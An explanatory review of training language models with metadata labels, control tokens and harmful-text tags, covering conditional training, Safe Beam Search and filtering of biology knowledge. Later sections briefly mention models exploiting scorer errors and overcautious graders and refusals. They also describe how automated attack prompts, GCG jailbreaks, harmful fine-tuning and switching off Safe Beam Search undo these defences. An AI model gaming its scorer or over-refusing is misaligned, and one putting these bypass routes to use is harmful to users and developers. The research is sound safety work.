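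Strong guidance can also override facts by making the model generate claims that fit the label's subject and tone, whether or not they are true. Fan and colleagues used the label of a personal blog about fashion and beauty and prompted the model for the reason Julius Caesar was assassinated. The output gave the reason as "his taste in makeup" at γ = 2 and as wearing too much jewellery at γ = 4. Respectable labels also led to false claims. With the address of a medical news site as the label, the model generated a text about Paris that placed the discoveries of insulin and X-rays there, although they were made in Toronto and Würzburg.

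### Fine and coarse labels

Topic labels did not speed up learning here, although Gao and colleagues had found them about as useful as web addresses. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up from the same group at the Swiss university EPFL, suggests that this was because the labels were less detailed. The first EPFL study had sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, while in the MeCo experiment a language model had described each document in a free-form phrase of two or three words.

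The follow-up used the same model size and corpus to compare coarse and fine versions of each label. The coarse quality score had three levels, because the corpus includes only pages rated 3, 4 or 5. The fine version multiplied the classifier's raw score by ten, giving whole numbers from about 25 to 50. The fine topic and format labels were free-form descriptions written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

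| Label before the text | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.3 |

The ordinary model scored 46.7 on the same nine tests, and the model trained with full addresses averaged 47.7 over three runs. For both kinds of label, then, the benefit depended on how detailed the label was. This fits the MeCo results, in which a random string for each site worked as well as the site's name, but the end of the address alone, such as "org", gave only half the gain.

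But the number of different labels cannot be the whole explanation, because about 25 levels of quality helped while 576 combinations of topic and format did not. In another *Beyond URLs* experiment, the researchers put the same five new tokens in front of 90% of the texts, so the tokens carried no information about any document. This model averaged 47.1, achieving two thirds of the gain from the fine labels. The network apparently learned to use the tokens to keep track of quality, since its attention to them differed between good and poor documents. Some of the benefit credited to labels may therefore come from the extra tokens themselves rather than the information in them.

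The researchers also tested the parts of the web address separately. The site's name alone gave a score of 47.2, and the rest of the address, such as the title of a Wikipedia article, gave 46.9. The opening "https://" gave 46.6, no better than using no label, although the model attended heavily to it. The full address did better than any part, whereas Gao and colleagues had found almost no difference between a site's name and the full address.

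In *Beyond URLs*, web addresses were the only label that visibly lowered training loss. The last part of an address often summarises the page, and the researchers attribute the lower loss to the model copying words from it. A lower training loss is therefore poor evidence that the model is learning anything lasting from a label.

The address and the fine quality score each helped on their own, but a model that saw both learned faster at first and then finished about level with the ordinary model. Nobody has explained this well. Fan and colleagues had already found that addresses stopped helping when combined with coarse labels, and suggested that the groups a model infers from addresses may conflict with the groups the researchers defined.

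The follow-up also tested what the models recognise when given no label. Classifiers identified a document's topic, quality and author more accurately from the activations of models trained with labels than from those of the ordinary model. This may be compatible with the grammar study's seemingly opposite result, because the classifiers read the activations after up to 100 tokens of text, and the models in the grammar study had largely recovered by that length.

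### Labels placed after the text

A label can also follow the document, so that the model must predict it. The loss then includes the label's tokens, so training rewards the model for tracking whatever the label records. The label can no longer help the model predict the text, because the text comes first.

Putting labels after the text helped less than putting them in front. Of the labels placed after the text in *Beyond URLs*, free-form descriptions of topic and format worked best, with an average score of 47.3, followed by coarse quality scores at 47.1. With these two labels, models matched the ordinary model's final score using 20% fewer tokens. Web addresses and fine-grained quality scores reached only 46.8.

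Coarse quality scores did better than fine ones when placed after the text, but worse when placed before it. The researchers suspect that learning to predict two digits after the text took up too much of the model's capacity, and classifiers did find less information about topic in its early layers. But the fine version trailed only because of one test of social reasoning, on which it scored 36.5 and the coarse version 40.6. Without that test, the fine version would have been slightly ahead.

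The label's position matters for safety because a label after the text cannot steer what the model writes. Training with labels there instead teaches the model to grade text it has just read. The model trained on fine-grained quality scores did this accurately when the researchers prompted it for a score. A developer who wants both abilities would need labels in both places, and these experiments did not test that combination.

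### Labels for place

General test scores are weak evidence of whether a model uses a label to choose between competing facts. *MAPLE* tests this directly with news from different countries. Its researchers trained 33 models with 500 million or 1 billion parameters, and two more with 3 billion, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. In the labelled runs, every article began with its web address, country and continent, while the matching runs used the same articles without those labels. The researchers then tested models with and without labels in the prompt, which separates the effect of labels in training from their effect in use.

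Their benchmark includes 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which school grades count as primary school. Each question comes with two countries and the correct answer for each. A model passes if it ranks the correct answer above the other for both countries when only the country in the prompt changes.

| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
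| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both columns show results with the country's label in the prompt. Labelled training added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. Most of the ability to switch came from naming the country in the prompt, which worked fairly well even for models trained without labels. The prompts also gave the country in plain words, such as by saying the question was about Sri Lanka. Because this wording differed between the two sizes, the larger gain at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion may not be due to size alone.

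The best model still failed on three quarters of the pairs. Qwen2.5-3B, a released base model not trained on the researchers' labels, passed about as often when given the same kind of prompt. Labelled training may help developers get more from a limited amount of text, but the experiment does not suggest it is the only way to make a model sensitive to place.

The web address again provided most of the benefit. In the training corpus, 42.7% of addresses contain a country code, and a model trained with addresses as its only metadata predicted news text nearly as well as one also given country and continent labels. Those two labels helped less without the address. Labels also could not replace missing data. When the researchers left a continent out of training, models predicted its news worse, with or without a label naming it.

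A brief round of instruction tuning weakened the effect. The 3-billion-parameter labelled model passed about 25% of the pairs before tuning and 14% afterwards. The tuning examples were general instructions with made-up addresses and countries attached, so the labels were no help in predicting the correct answers. This may have taught the model to rely on labels less. Developers who want labels to keep working after post-training probably need tuning examples in which the labels help predict the answer.

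### Missing and wrong labels

*MAPLE* used a separate pair of 1-billion-parameter models to measure how much a missing label worsens prediction. It reports perplexity, a measure of prediction error that roughly corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training | Label present in test | Label missing in test |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
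| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The labelled model is about 6% better than the ordinary one when each is tested in the format it was trained on, and about 5% worse when neither has a label. It was trained only on labelled articles, unlike the models in the grammar study and at EPFL. Gao and colleagues saw the same kind of drop on question-answering tests when they labelled every document. The ordinary model also improved slightly when it received a label, presumably because it could use the country and newspaper name like any other text.

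Wrong labels cause a different problem. The researchers replaced the address, country and continent with incorrect ones for 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the benchmark questions. The labelled model's accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose, while that of the ordinary model, which was tested without labels, barely changed. The labelled model had been trained to answer for the place on the label, so its accuracy depended on the label being correct.

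Even a correct label can lower a model's accuracy if its format is unfamiliar. The researchers added their labels to the prompts of released models from several companies. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B lost 8 percentage points on the benchmark overall, while a 2-billion-parameter chat model from the Qwen3.5 family gained 2.7. Both models became better at switching between countries, so the Llama model lost accuracy mainly on questions that already named the country.

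### Labels in a large production model

All of these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. *Step 3.5 Flash* is far larger, although it uses only 11 billion parameters per token. Its metadata line combines coarse categories, such as code, book, paper or web page, with the more specific source.

While the loss still included the label, early in pretraining, the model also had to learn how common each kind of source is in the corpus, in addition to what each source contains:

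p(label, text) = p(label) × p(text | label)

Removing the label from the loss left only the second factor to learn. Gao and colleagues, who left the label out of the loss from the start, do not report testing this two-stage schedule.

The developers cite earlier research as evidence that labels help, but they did not measure the benefit themselves. They did run controlled comparisons for other choices, training test models with 30 billion and 100 billion parameters to compare ways of arranging attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. Similar runs with and without labels would have shown whether the gains seen in small models persist at that size. The finished model performs well on coding and mathematics, so labels do not prevent a model from becoming strong, but we cannot tell from its scores how much they contributed.

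## Training on human-preference scores

Korbak and colleagues tested labels for whether anyone would want a model to write something like a given text, whereas the labels in *Step 3.5 Flash* record a text's type and source. An automatic scorer graded every sentence of Korbak's training text, and a control token before each sentence marked it as good or bad. The researchers hoped this would let a model learn from offensive or careless text without imitating it later.

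### From a score to a control token

The method cuts each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code. A scorer R gives each segment a number, with higher numbers for more acceptable text. Segments that reach a threshold t get a "good" token in front, and all others get a "bad" token. The model then trains on all the segments by ordinary next-token prediction. To use the model, the developer starts the text with the "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

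The developer has to block the "bad" token because the training loss covers the control tokens, so the model learns to write them. MeCo, by contrast, leaves its labels out of the loss. After a few hostile sentences, the model would assign a high probability to another "bad" token and might produce one. In the tests on ordinary text, Korbak and colleagues blocked both tokens after the first "good", so only the opening sentence had a label. In the tests on code, the model could write a new "good" token before every line, and the researchers deleted these tokens from the output.

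Labelling single segments worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general abilities and barely increased unwanted text. MeCo leaves far more of its training unlabelled (10%), but Korbak and colleagues' method always supplies a label when people use the model.

The two tokens split the text unevenly. For toxicity, the threshold was a probability of 0.00056, so a sentence with a 1% predicted chance of being toxic counted as bad. "Bad" therefore covers plenty of harmless text, and "good" is closer to "almost certainly inoffensive".

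### Five ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using a corpus's scores, and with standard training, which ignores them. In the table, xᵢ is a segment, cᵢ is its control token, and α and β are constants the developer chooses.

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Standard | Σ log p(xᵢ given earlier text) |
| Conditional training | Σ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ given earlier tokens and text) |
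| Filtering | The standard sum, but only for documents whose average score is above t |
| Unlikelihood training | Σ over good segments of log p(xᵢ given earlier text) + α Σ over tokens in bad segments of log(1 − p(token given earlier text)) |
| Reward-weighted regression | Σ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) × log p(xᵢ given earlier text) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but with R(xᵢ) − V in place of R(xᵢ), where V is the model's own estimate of the score |

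Filtering removes bad documents from the training data. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers repeated the remaining documents. Unlikelihood training uses the bad segments but lowers the probability of every token in them, including harmless words such as "the". Advantage-weighted regression favours segments that score higher than the model's estimate, V, and has an extra term to train that estimate.

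The two regression methods give better text more weight, but they had little effect because of the constants used. For toxicity, R runs from −1 for certainly toxic text to 0 for certainly clean text, and reward-weighted regression used β = 1. A certainly toxic sentence therefore has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, so the model is still trained to imitate it at more than a third of the usual strength. For personal data, β was 10 and R was the negative number of private details per character. One detail in a sentence of 100 characters gives a weight of 0.999, which is almost the same as in standard training.

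### Asking for a high reward

Conditional training closely resembles a method from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and the rewards it earned. A decision transformer, for example, trains on sequences of rewards, situations and actions. When its user then specifies a high reward, the model produces the kind of action that usually accompanied high rewards in the training data. In conditional training, the "good" token corresponds to the high reward and the sentence to the action.

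Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result with Bayes' rule:

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text)

The first factor is how common a text is in the training data, and the second is the chance that the scorer approves of it. For a single sentence and a fixed threshold, the second factor is either one or zero. After the "good" token, a perfectly trained model would therefore write only approved sentences, in the same relative proportions as they appear on the web.

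Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, aims at something similar. It rewards a model for high-scoring text and penalises it for moving away from the pretrained model. Korbak derives the ideal outcome, in which each text has a probability proportional to

p(text) × exp(R(text)/β)

If the reward is the logarithm of p(good | text) and β is 1, this is the same distribution as before. Reinforcement learning reaches it by having the model write new text and making high-scoring text more likely, while conditional training reaches it by learning only from existing text.

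### Results on three kinds of unwanted text

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They chose three problems that a program can score.

| Problem | Training text | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection | Detoxify, as in the MeCo toxicity test |
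| Personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | A checker for PEP 8, the official style guide |

Apart from Detoxify, the scorers rely mostly on rules, so "human preferences" is a generous description of what they measure.

The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and ran the same scorers on them. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold drop. An ordinary model has never seen the "good" token, so it has no associations with it. None of this drop can therefore come from such associations, whereas some of the drop under Wikipedia's address in the MeCo experiments could. Toxicity was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more labelled text would have lowered it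 further.

Filtering was the strongest alternative. It produced the cleanest Python style of all the methods, but on personal data and code it moved the model's output furthest from that of a reference model. The reference was GPT-3 for text and Codex, a related programming model, for code, and the researchers used similarity to it as a rough measure of general ability. This measure favours standard training, because GPT-3 was trained that way, so they also tested the models trained on ordinary text by fine-tuning them on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

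| Training | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

After fine-tuning, conditionally trained models scored within a point of ordinary ones, about as much as scores varied between repeated fine-tuning runs. On toxicity, the model trained with reward-weighted regression scored not far above the 53.4 of a model with no pretraining. Conditionally trained models were also slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. Their output used a somewhat narrower vocabulary but didn't become repetitive.

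Code was the exception, with conditional training scoring below standard training on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, and no better than filtering or the regression methods. Filtering matched standard training only when each model had 100 attempts at every problem. Evidently a model can get better at the tidy spacing and short lines that a style checker rewards while getting worse at writing programs that run.

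### Labels throughout training or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling from the start with the usual practice of correcting a model afterwards. To test later correction, they took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used labelled text for the rest. The table shows the scores for personal data, where lower is better.

| Text with labels | Score |
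|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
| The last 1.66 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| The last 330 million tokens or so | 0.0023 |

The paper's text attributes the last score to fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens, and Korbak's thesis repeats the figure, but it is almost certainly a slip. The set-up description gives 300 million tokens of fine-tuning after 2.97 billion of ordinary training, and the charts give 330 million. Fine-tuning on 3.3 billion would have doubled the total. The paper also describes labelling from the start as two to three times more effective than labelling only the last 300 million tokens, but the scores give a ratio of about 1.8.

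Labelling throughout training also did clearly better on toxicity, and it did better on code style. Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching a model good behaviour from the start is better than teaching it bad behaviour and then trying to remove it.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more labelled text, because the model with labels from the start saw ten times as much labelled text as the one with labels for only the last tenth of training. The models that got labels later were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had to add the two control tokens to a finished vocabulary, which made these models noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. A fairer test would give every model the control tokens from the start and the same number of labelled sentences, and vary only when those sentences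 appear.

In another respect, the comparison gave late labelling an advantage, because even the shorter run took up 10% of training, while the fine-tuning projects that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.1% and 1.6%. But all of these runs used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it was not competitive with the supervised runs. We therefore cannot infer from their results how labelled pretraining compares with the much more developed post-training of current assistants.

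### Prompts that try to provoke the model

A model can behave well without a hostile prompt and still produce unwanted text when given one. Korbak and colleagues tested this by using InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as an automated attacker that wrote prompts likely to elicit unwanted text. In each of ten rounds, the most successful prompts so far tended to serve as examples for the next batch. The researchers placed the "good" token before every prompt and did not mention control tokens in the attacker's instructions, so the test does not cover forged labels.

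After ten rounds of attack, the labelled models' average scores on toxicity and personal data were up to ten times better than the ordinary model's. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds to bring the labelled model to the level that a model with late labels reached after one. But unwanted text kept increasing with each round and showed no sign of levelling off, so an attacker who ran more rounds would presumably have got further.

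Averages over many prompts also don't show what the single most effective prompt can do. The paper's appendix lists the strongest prompts from each search, with the average score of the model's responses, where higher scores are worse.

| Problem | Strongest prompt, ordinary model | Strongest prompt, labelled model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

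The labelled model was much less toxic than the ordinary one, even in the worst case. For personal data and code formatting, the attacker found a prompt that worked better against the labelled model than any it found against the ordinary one. The code comparison is unreliable because the score includes the prompt, which may already have been badly formatted. The result for personal data is harder to dismiss. A developer concerned about rare leaks needs to know the worst case, and these searches do not show that labels improve it.

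Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity, where the strongest prompt against it produced a score of only 0.008. But the same model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, and unlikelihood training was the least robust method on personal data. Conditional training was more consistent, which matters to a developer who can't try every method on every kind of harm.

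### What the scorer rewards

The "good" token stands for whatever the scorer approves of, and this can differ a great deal from what people want. Consider two hypothetical forum comments:

- "A course of antibiotics will clear up your cold in a couple of days."
- "Antibiotics don't work on colds, you idiot."

If a toxicity scorer assigns the tokens, a false but polite comment would get the "good" token and a true but rude one would get the "bad" token. Suppose that 60% of comments on a question are right and 40% are wrong, and that half of the right ones are rude while all of the wrong ones are polite. Out of 100 comments, 30 right ones and 40 wrong ones would get the "good" token. Conditioning on that token would raise the share of false answers from 40% to 57%, even though the scorer had made no mistake about rudeness. Filtering out the rude comments would have the same effect.

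The personal-data experiment has a similar problem. Its scorer counts the names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and passwords, and with a threshold of zero, a single detection marks a sentence as bad. "Paris is the capital of France" would fail. A model can do well on this test by avoiding names, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that it protects private information.

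The same scorers graded the training text and the final output, so the main results could not reveal such blind spots. In one experiment, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used a separate classifier as a filter so that the same scorer would not both select and grade the text. Korbak and colleagues could have had people read a sample of the output, or at least used a second toxicity classifier. A thirteenfold drop is too large to come only from one classifier's quirks, but another classifier may give a different factor.

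A better scorer would help, though Korbak argues that nobody can ever be certain of having the right one. People disagree about what is preferable. In two well-known projects that the thesis cites, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Models trained to maximise a score also find text that exploits the scorer's errors. Korbak sees closeness to human writing as a safeguard against this. Conditional training provides it because the model imitates approved text that people wrote and does not search for new ways to score well. This is part of a broader argument for using the method to align more capable models. Imitating human text does not protect against errors that are already common in it, such as the polite advice about antibiotics.

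### Larger models and later methods

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested toxicity labels on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They labelled 35% of their 2,000-token passages with plain-English phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post". They gave each model prompts from a standard toxicity test and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 0.14 when the non-toxic label came before the prompt, which was 61% lower than for an ordinary model, while filtering lowered it by 17%.

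Most of the improvement disappeared when the label was missing from the prompt. The researchers did not test whether an ordinary model would also write more politely after the words "This is a non-toxic post", so it is unclear how much the labelled training contributed. Like Korbak and colleagues, they used the same scorer for both the labels and the test, in their case Google's Perspective API, though they cite evidence that its scores closely track human ratings.

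Google used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a much larger model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that PaLM 2 got good results with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. This is the most prominent use of the method, but according to *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, Google's report gives too little detail about the tokens for anyone to reproduce them. The report also omits the toxicity threshold and the length of text that Google scored.

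PaLM 2 may also show how a scorer's errors spread. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) found that the model's own safety ratings of 12,700 generated texts correlated with Perspective API scores. The researchers had noticed that PaLM 2's ratings were poorly calibrated, and they suspect Perspective as the source of the problem. This is a conjecture, and a safety rating can have sources other than the pretraining tokens.

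A more recent method, Self-Improving Pretraining, drops the labels and uses another model as a judge during pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and cites the work of Korbak and colleagues as an early example of building safety into pretraining. In the paper's main safety experiment, a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 16 continuations of each training passage. The judge compared these with the original continuation, and training moved the model towards the best and away from the worst. The average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. A different, much larger model graded the results, which partly answers the objection about using one scorer twice.

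The same experiments show that a high safety score does not by itself mean a model is useful. One variant, trained on its own continuations without a judge, collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols that scored 99.5 for safety, higher than any useful version. Training for safety also did not make the models more factual, so a developer who wants both has to reward factuality too. Tan and colleagues suggest control tokens for cases where unsafe text is legitimate, such as a villain's lines in a film script, but their own method does not include them.

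The largest controlled tests of labels from an automatic judge measure ability, not safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents for expertise, accuracy and other qualities, and put the grade before the text as one of five levels from low to high. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch this way, labelling only the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 over eight tests, compared with 43.1 for standard training. The standard model could use the same labels in its prompts, so the gain comes from training with them. The score on HumanEval, which tests whether code works, rose from 32.8 to 37.7. Labels for good code can evidently help a model program, even though labels for tidy code did not.

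The compute needed to score text is unlikely to keep developers from trying this with safety labels. Cui and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token with a finished model takes about 2. Detoxify has 124 million parameters, the same as the models that Korbak and colleagues trained, so scoring all of the text once would have added about a third to the compute used for training. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the same scorer would add about half a percent.

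A bigger practical obstacle may be that the developer has to choose the labels before pretraining begins. Castillo and colleagues point out that anyone who later wants to control something else has to repeat pretraining, so they replaced the "good" and "bad" tokens with 844 automatically discovered features in a 3-billion-parameter model.

None of these projects repeated the full comparison between the five methods, or between early and late labels, on a larger model, so the thirteenfold drop in toxicity still comes only from models with 124 million parameters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* comes closest to repeating the timing comparison. It varied when the interventions began in models with 1.7 billion parameters, but it combined harm tags with rewritten text and example refusals, and an earlier start again meant more safety data.

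## Tagging harmful text instead of removing it

Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token before nearly every sentence. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) marked only harmful text, using one special token that reads "potentially unsafe content", and trained models about 14 times as large. Developers more often delete harmful text than tag it. Whether tagging is better depends on the kind of harm.

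### Scoring text and placing the tag

Tagging starts with a safety score for each text, from 0 for harmless to 5 for the most harmful. Maini and colleagues had a large OpenAI model grade a sample of web pages, then used two cheaper graders on the full corpus: a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same instructions and a small classifier trained on the graded sample. Each text receives the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Automatic graders can be far too cautious. One model the researchers tested gave an article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

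The researchers then inserted the tag at a random 5% of positions in each unsafe text, or about 100 tags in a passage of 2,000 tokens. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Safe text never contains the tag. As with the "good" and "bad" tokens, the model learns to predict the tag.

Random placement gives the tag's probability a simple meaning. For a perfectly trained model,

p(tag comes next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

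A tag probability of 4% would therefore mean that the text is 80% likely to be unsafe. In effect, the model has learned to estimate whether text is unsafe while generating it.

By the same reasoning, each position without a tag is slight evidence that a text is safe and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.95. After 100 such positions, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 170. This is a weakness because a model's own answer normally contains no tags, so a perfect predictor would assign a harmful answer lower and lower odds of being unsafe as it got longer. Real networks probably don't follow this arithmetic closely, but it is a reason to compare the tag's probability between candidate answers of the same length rather than set a fixed threshold.

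### One step of Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search also computes the probability that the harmful-text tag would come next after each extended answer. It drops the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Suppose someone asks how to get onto a neighbour's wireless network, and the search keeps two beams. In this made-up example, "You can" has a probability of 0.30 so far and "You should" has 0.20. Each beam has three likely next words.

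| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can guess | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 4.0% | Dropped as risky |
| You can crack | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 4.5% | Dropped as risky |
| You can ask | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.4% | Passes, but too improbable |
| You should ask | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0.3% | Kept |
| You should try | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 | 2.0% | Dropped as risky |
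| You should not | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 | 0.6% | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "You can guess" and "You can crack". The safe version continues with "You should ask" and "You should not".

The search always discards half of the candidates, whether all of them are harmless or all are harmful. It can therefore only find a refusal to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. It also needs a separate prediction for every candidate, so it takes more compute than ordinary beam search.

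### How much the tag contributes

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. Maini and colleagues report that their full method lowers it from 38.8% to 8.4%. Besides adding the tag, they rewrote moderately harmful pages with explanatory context, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turned those dialogues into articles on moral questions.

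Safety post-training brought the rate close to zero for every model, which hid the differences between them. The researchers therefore compared the models after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
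| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with the harm tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The last step accounts for 11.6 of the 30.4 points, a little over a third of the improvement. Even this gain cannot be attributed to tagged pretraining alone, because the last step also changed how the model's words were selected and added some tagged examples to post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* describes the tag as substantially less effective without Safe Beam Search.

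Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during fine-tuning, which left the attack success rate at about 30% after the mathematics training. They conclude that the tag has to be in pretraining. But the two models also differed in their training data. The model with the late tag learned from ordinary web text, while the one with the early tag also had rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, which had already brought the rate down to 20%. The late tag then lowered the rate by about 9 points and the early tag by about 12. The early tag still did better in relative terms, preventing more than half of the remaining successful attacks, compared with less than a quarter for the late tag. A fair test would give both models the same rewritten data and change only when the tag appears.

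### Durability in outside tests

Two other groups have tested the released model, SafeLM. *Can Native Safety Travel?* applied the same post-training, then the same mathematics fine-tuning, to SafeLM and a standard model. The average attack success rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for the standard model. These rates are far below those Maini and colleagues reported on the same four sets of harmful requests, so the comparison between models within each study is more informative than the absolute rates.

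SafeLM averaged 27% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48% for the standard model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* presents this gap as a possible drawback of safety pretraining. But Maini and colleagues' own model trained on unfiltered text averages about 28% on the same tests, so the gap more likely comes from other differences between the two released models. Those differences may also affect the safety comparison.

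Harmful fine-tuning data did much more damage. When the researchers replaced 20% of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers, SafeLM gave harmful answers to 23% of a separate set of questions. When they replaced 40%, it gave harmful answers to 41%. It was still much safer than the standard model. In *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuning SafeLM on harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on it above 75%, or above 60% with Safe Beam Search. Safety pretraining thus protects well against customers who weaken a model by accident, but much less against someone who deliberately tries to make it unsafe.

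Developers may not have to repeat this pretraining for every model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* used SafeLM to correct a standard model's predictions token by token on text that the standard model had generated. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the corrected model had an attack success rate of 5.16% and kept its general ability.

### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested whether pretraining data should include harmful material from the start. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text were added to the safe text either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. One further model trained only on safe text throughout.

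| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that training on safe text alone raised the attack success rate.

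Safe Beam Search needs accurate tag probabilities, and a model trained with the tag from the start gets more training in predicting it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers did best on models trained with tags from the start. Without tags, starting early made only a slight difference.

The optimised jailbreaks are an exception to this account. They come from GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a particular model comply when added to a harmful request. Against these strings, Safe Beam Search worked significantly better with a start at 20% or 60% than at 0%. So the model whose activations separated harmful text most cleanly was not the hardest to attack, which is a reason not to treat the classifier results as a measure of safety.

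With Safe Beam Search, models that started earlier refused slightly more harmless requests, although more of the answers they did give were helpful. With ordinary decoding, they complied with harmless requests slightly more often.

An earlier start also means more safety data. The model sees 600 billion tokens of the mixed data with a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. The researchers point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, but there could still be an ideal amount. If it were somewhere between 240 and 480 billion tokens, the middle starts would be safest under ordinary decoding even if timing had no effect. The reported error ranges also cover only repeated sampling from each model, not how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

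### When removal works

The best evidence for removing text concerns dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on topics relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, or 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

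The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they scored each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

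*Can Native Safety Travel?* confirms that the effect of filtering survives harmless fine-tuning. One filtered model scored 24.6% on such questions before mathematics training and 25.2% after, where guessing gives 25%. Another model, which had learned the material and then undergone an unlearning procedure, rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts, and getting good data for this may be harder than getting computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. A tagged model, however, already contains the facts, and anyone who has its weights can switch off Safe Beam Search.

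Removing harmful text doesn't fully protect a model either. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what had been filtered out of its training data. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from answering from such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

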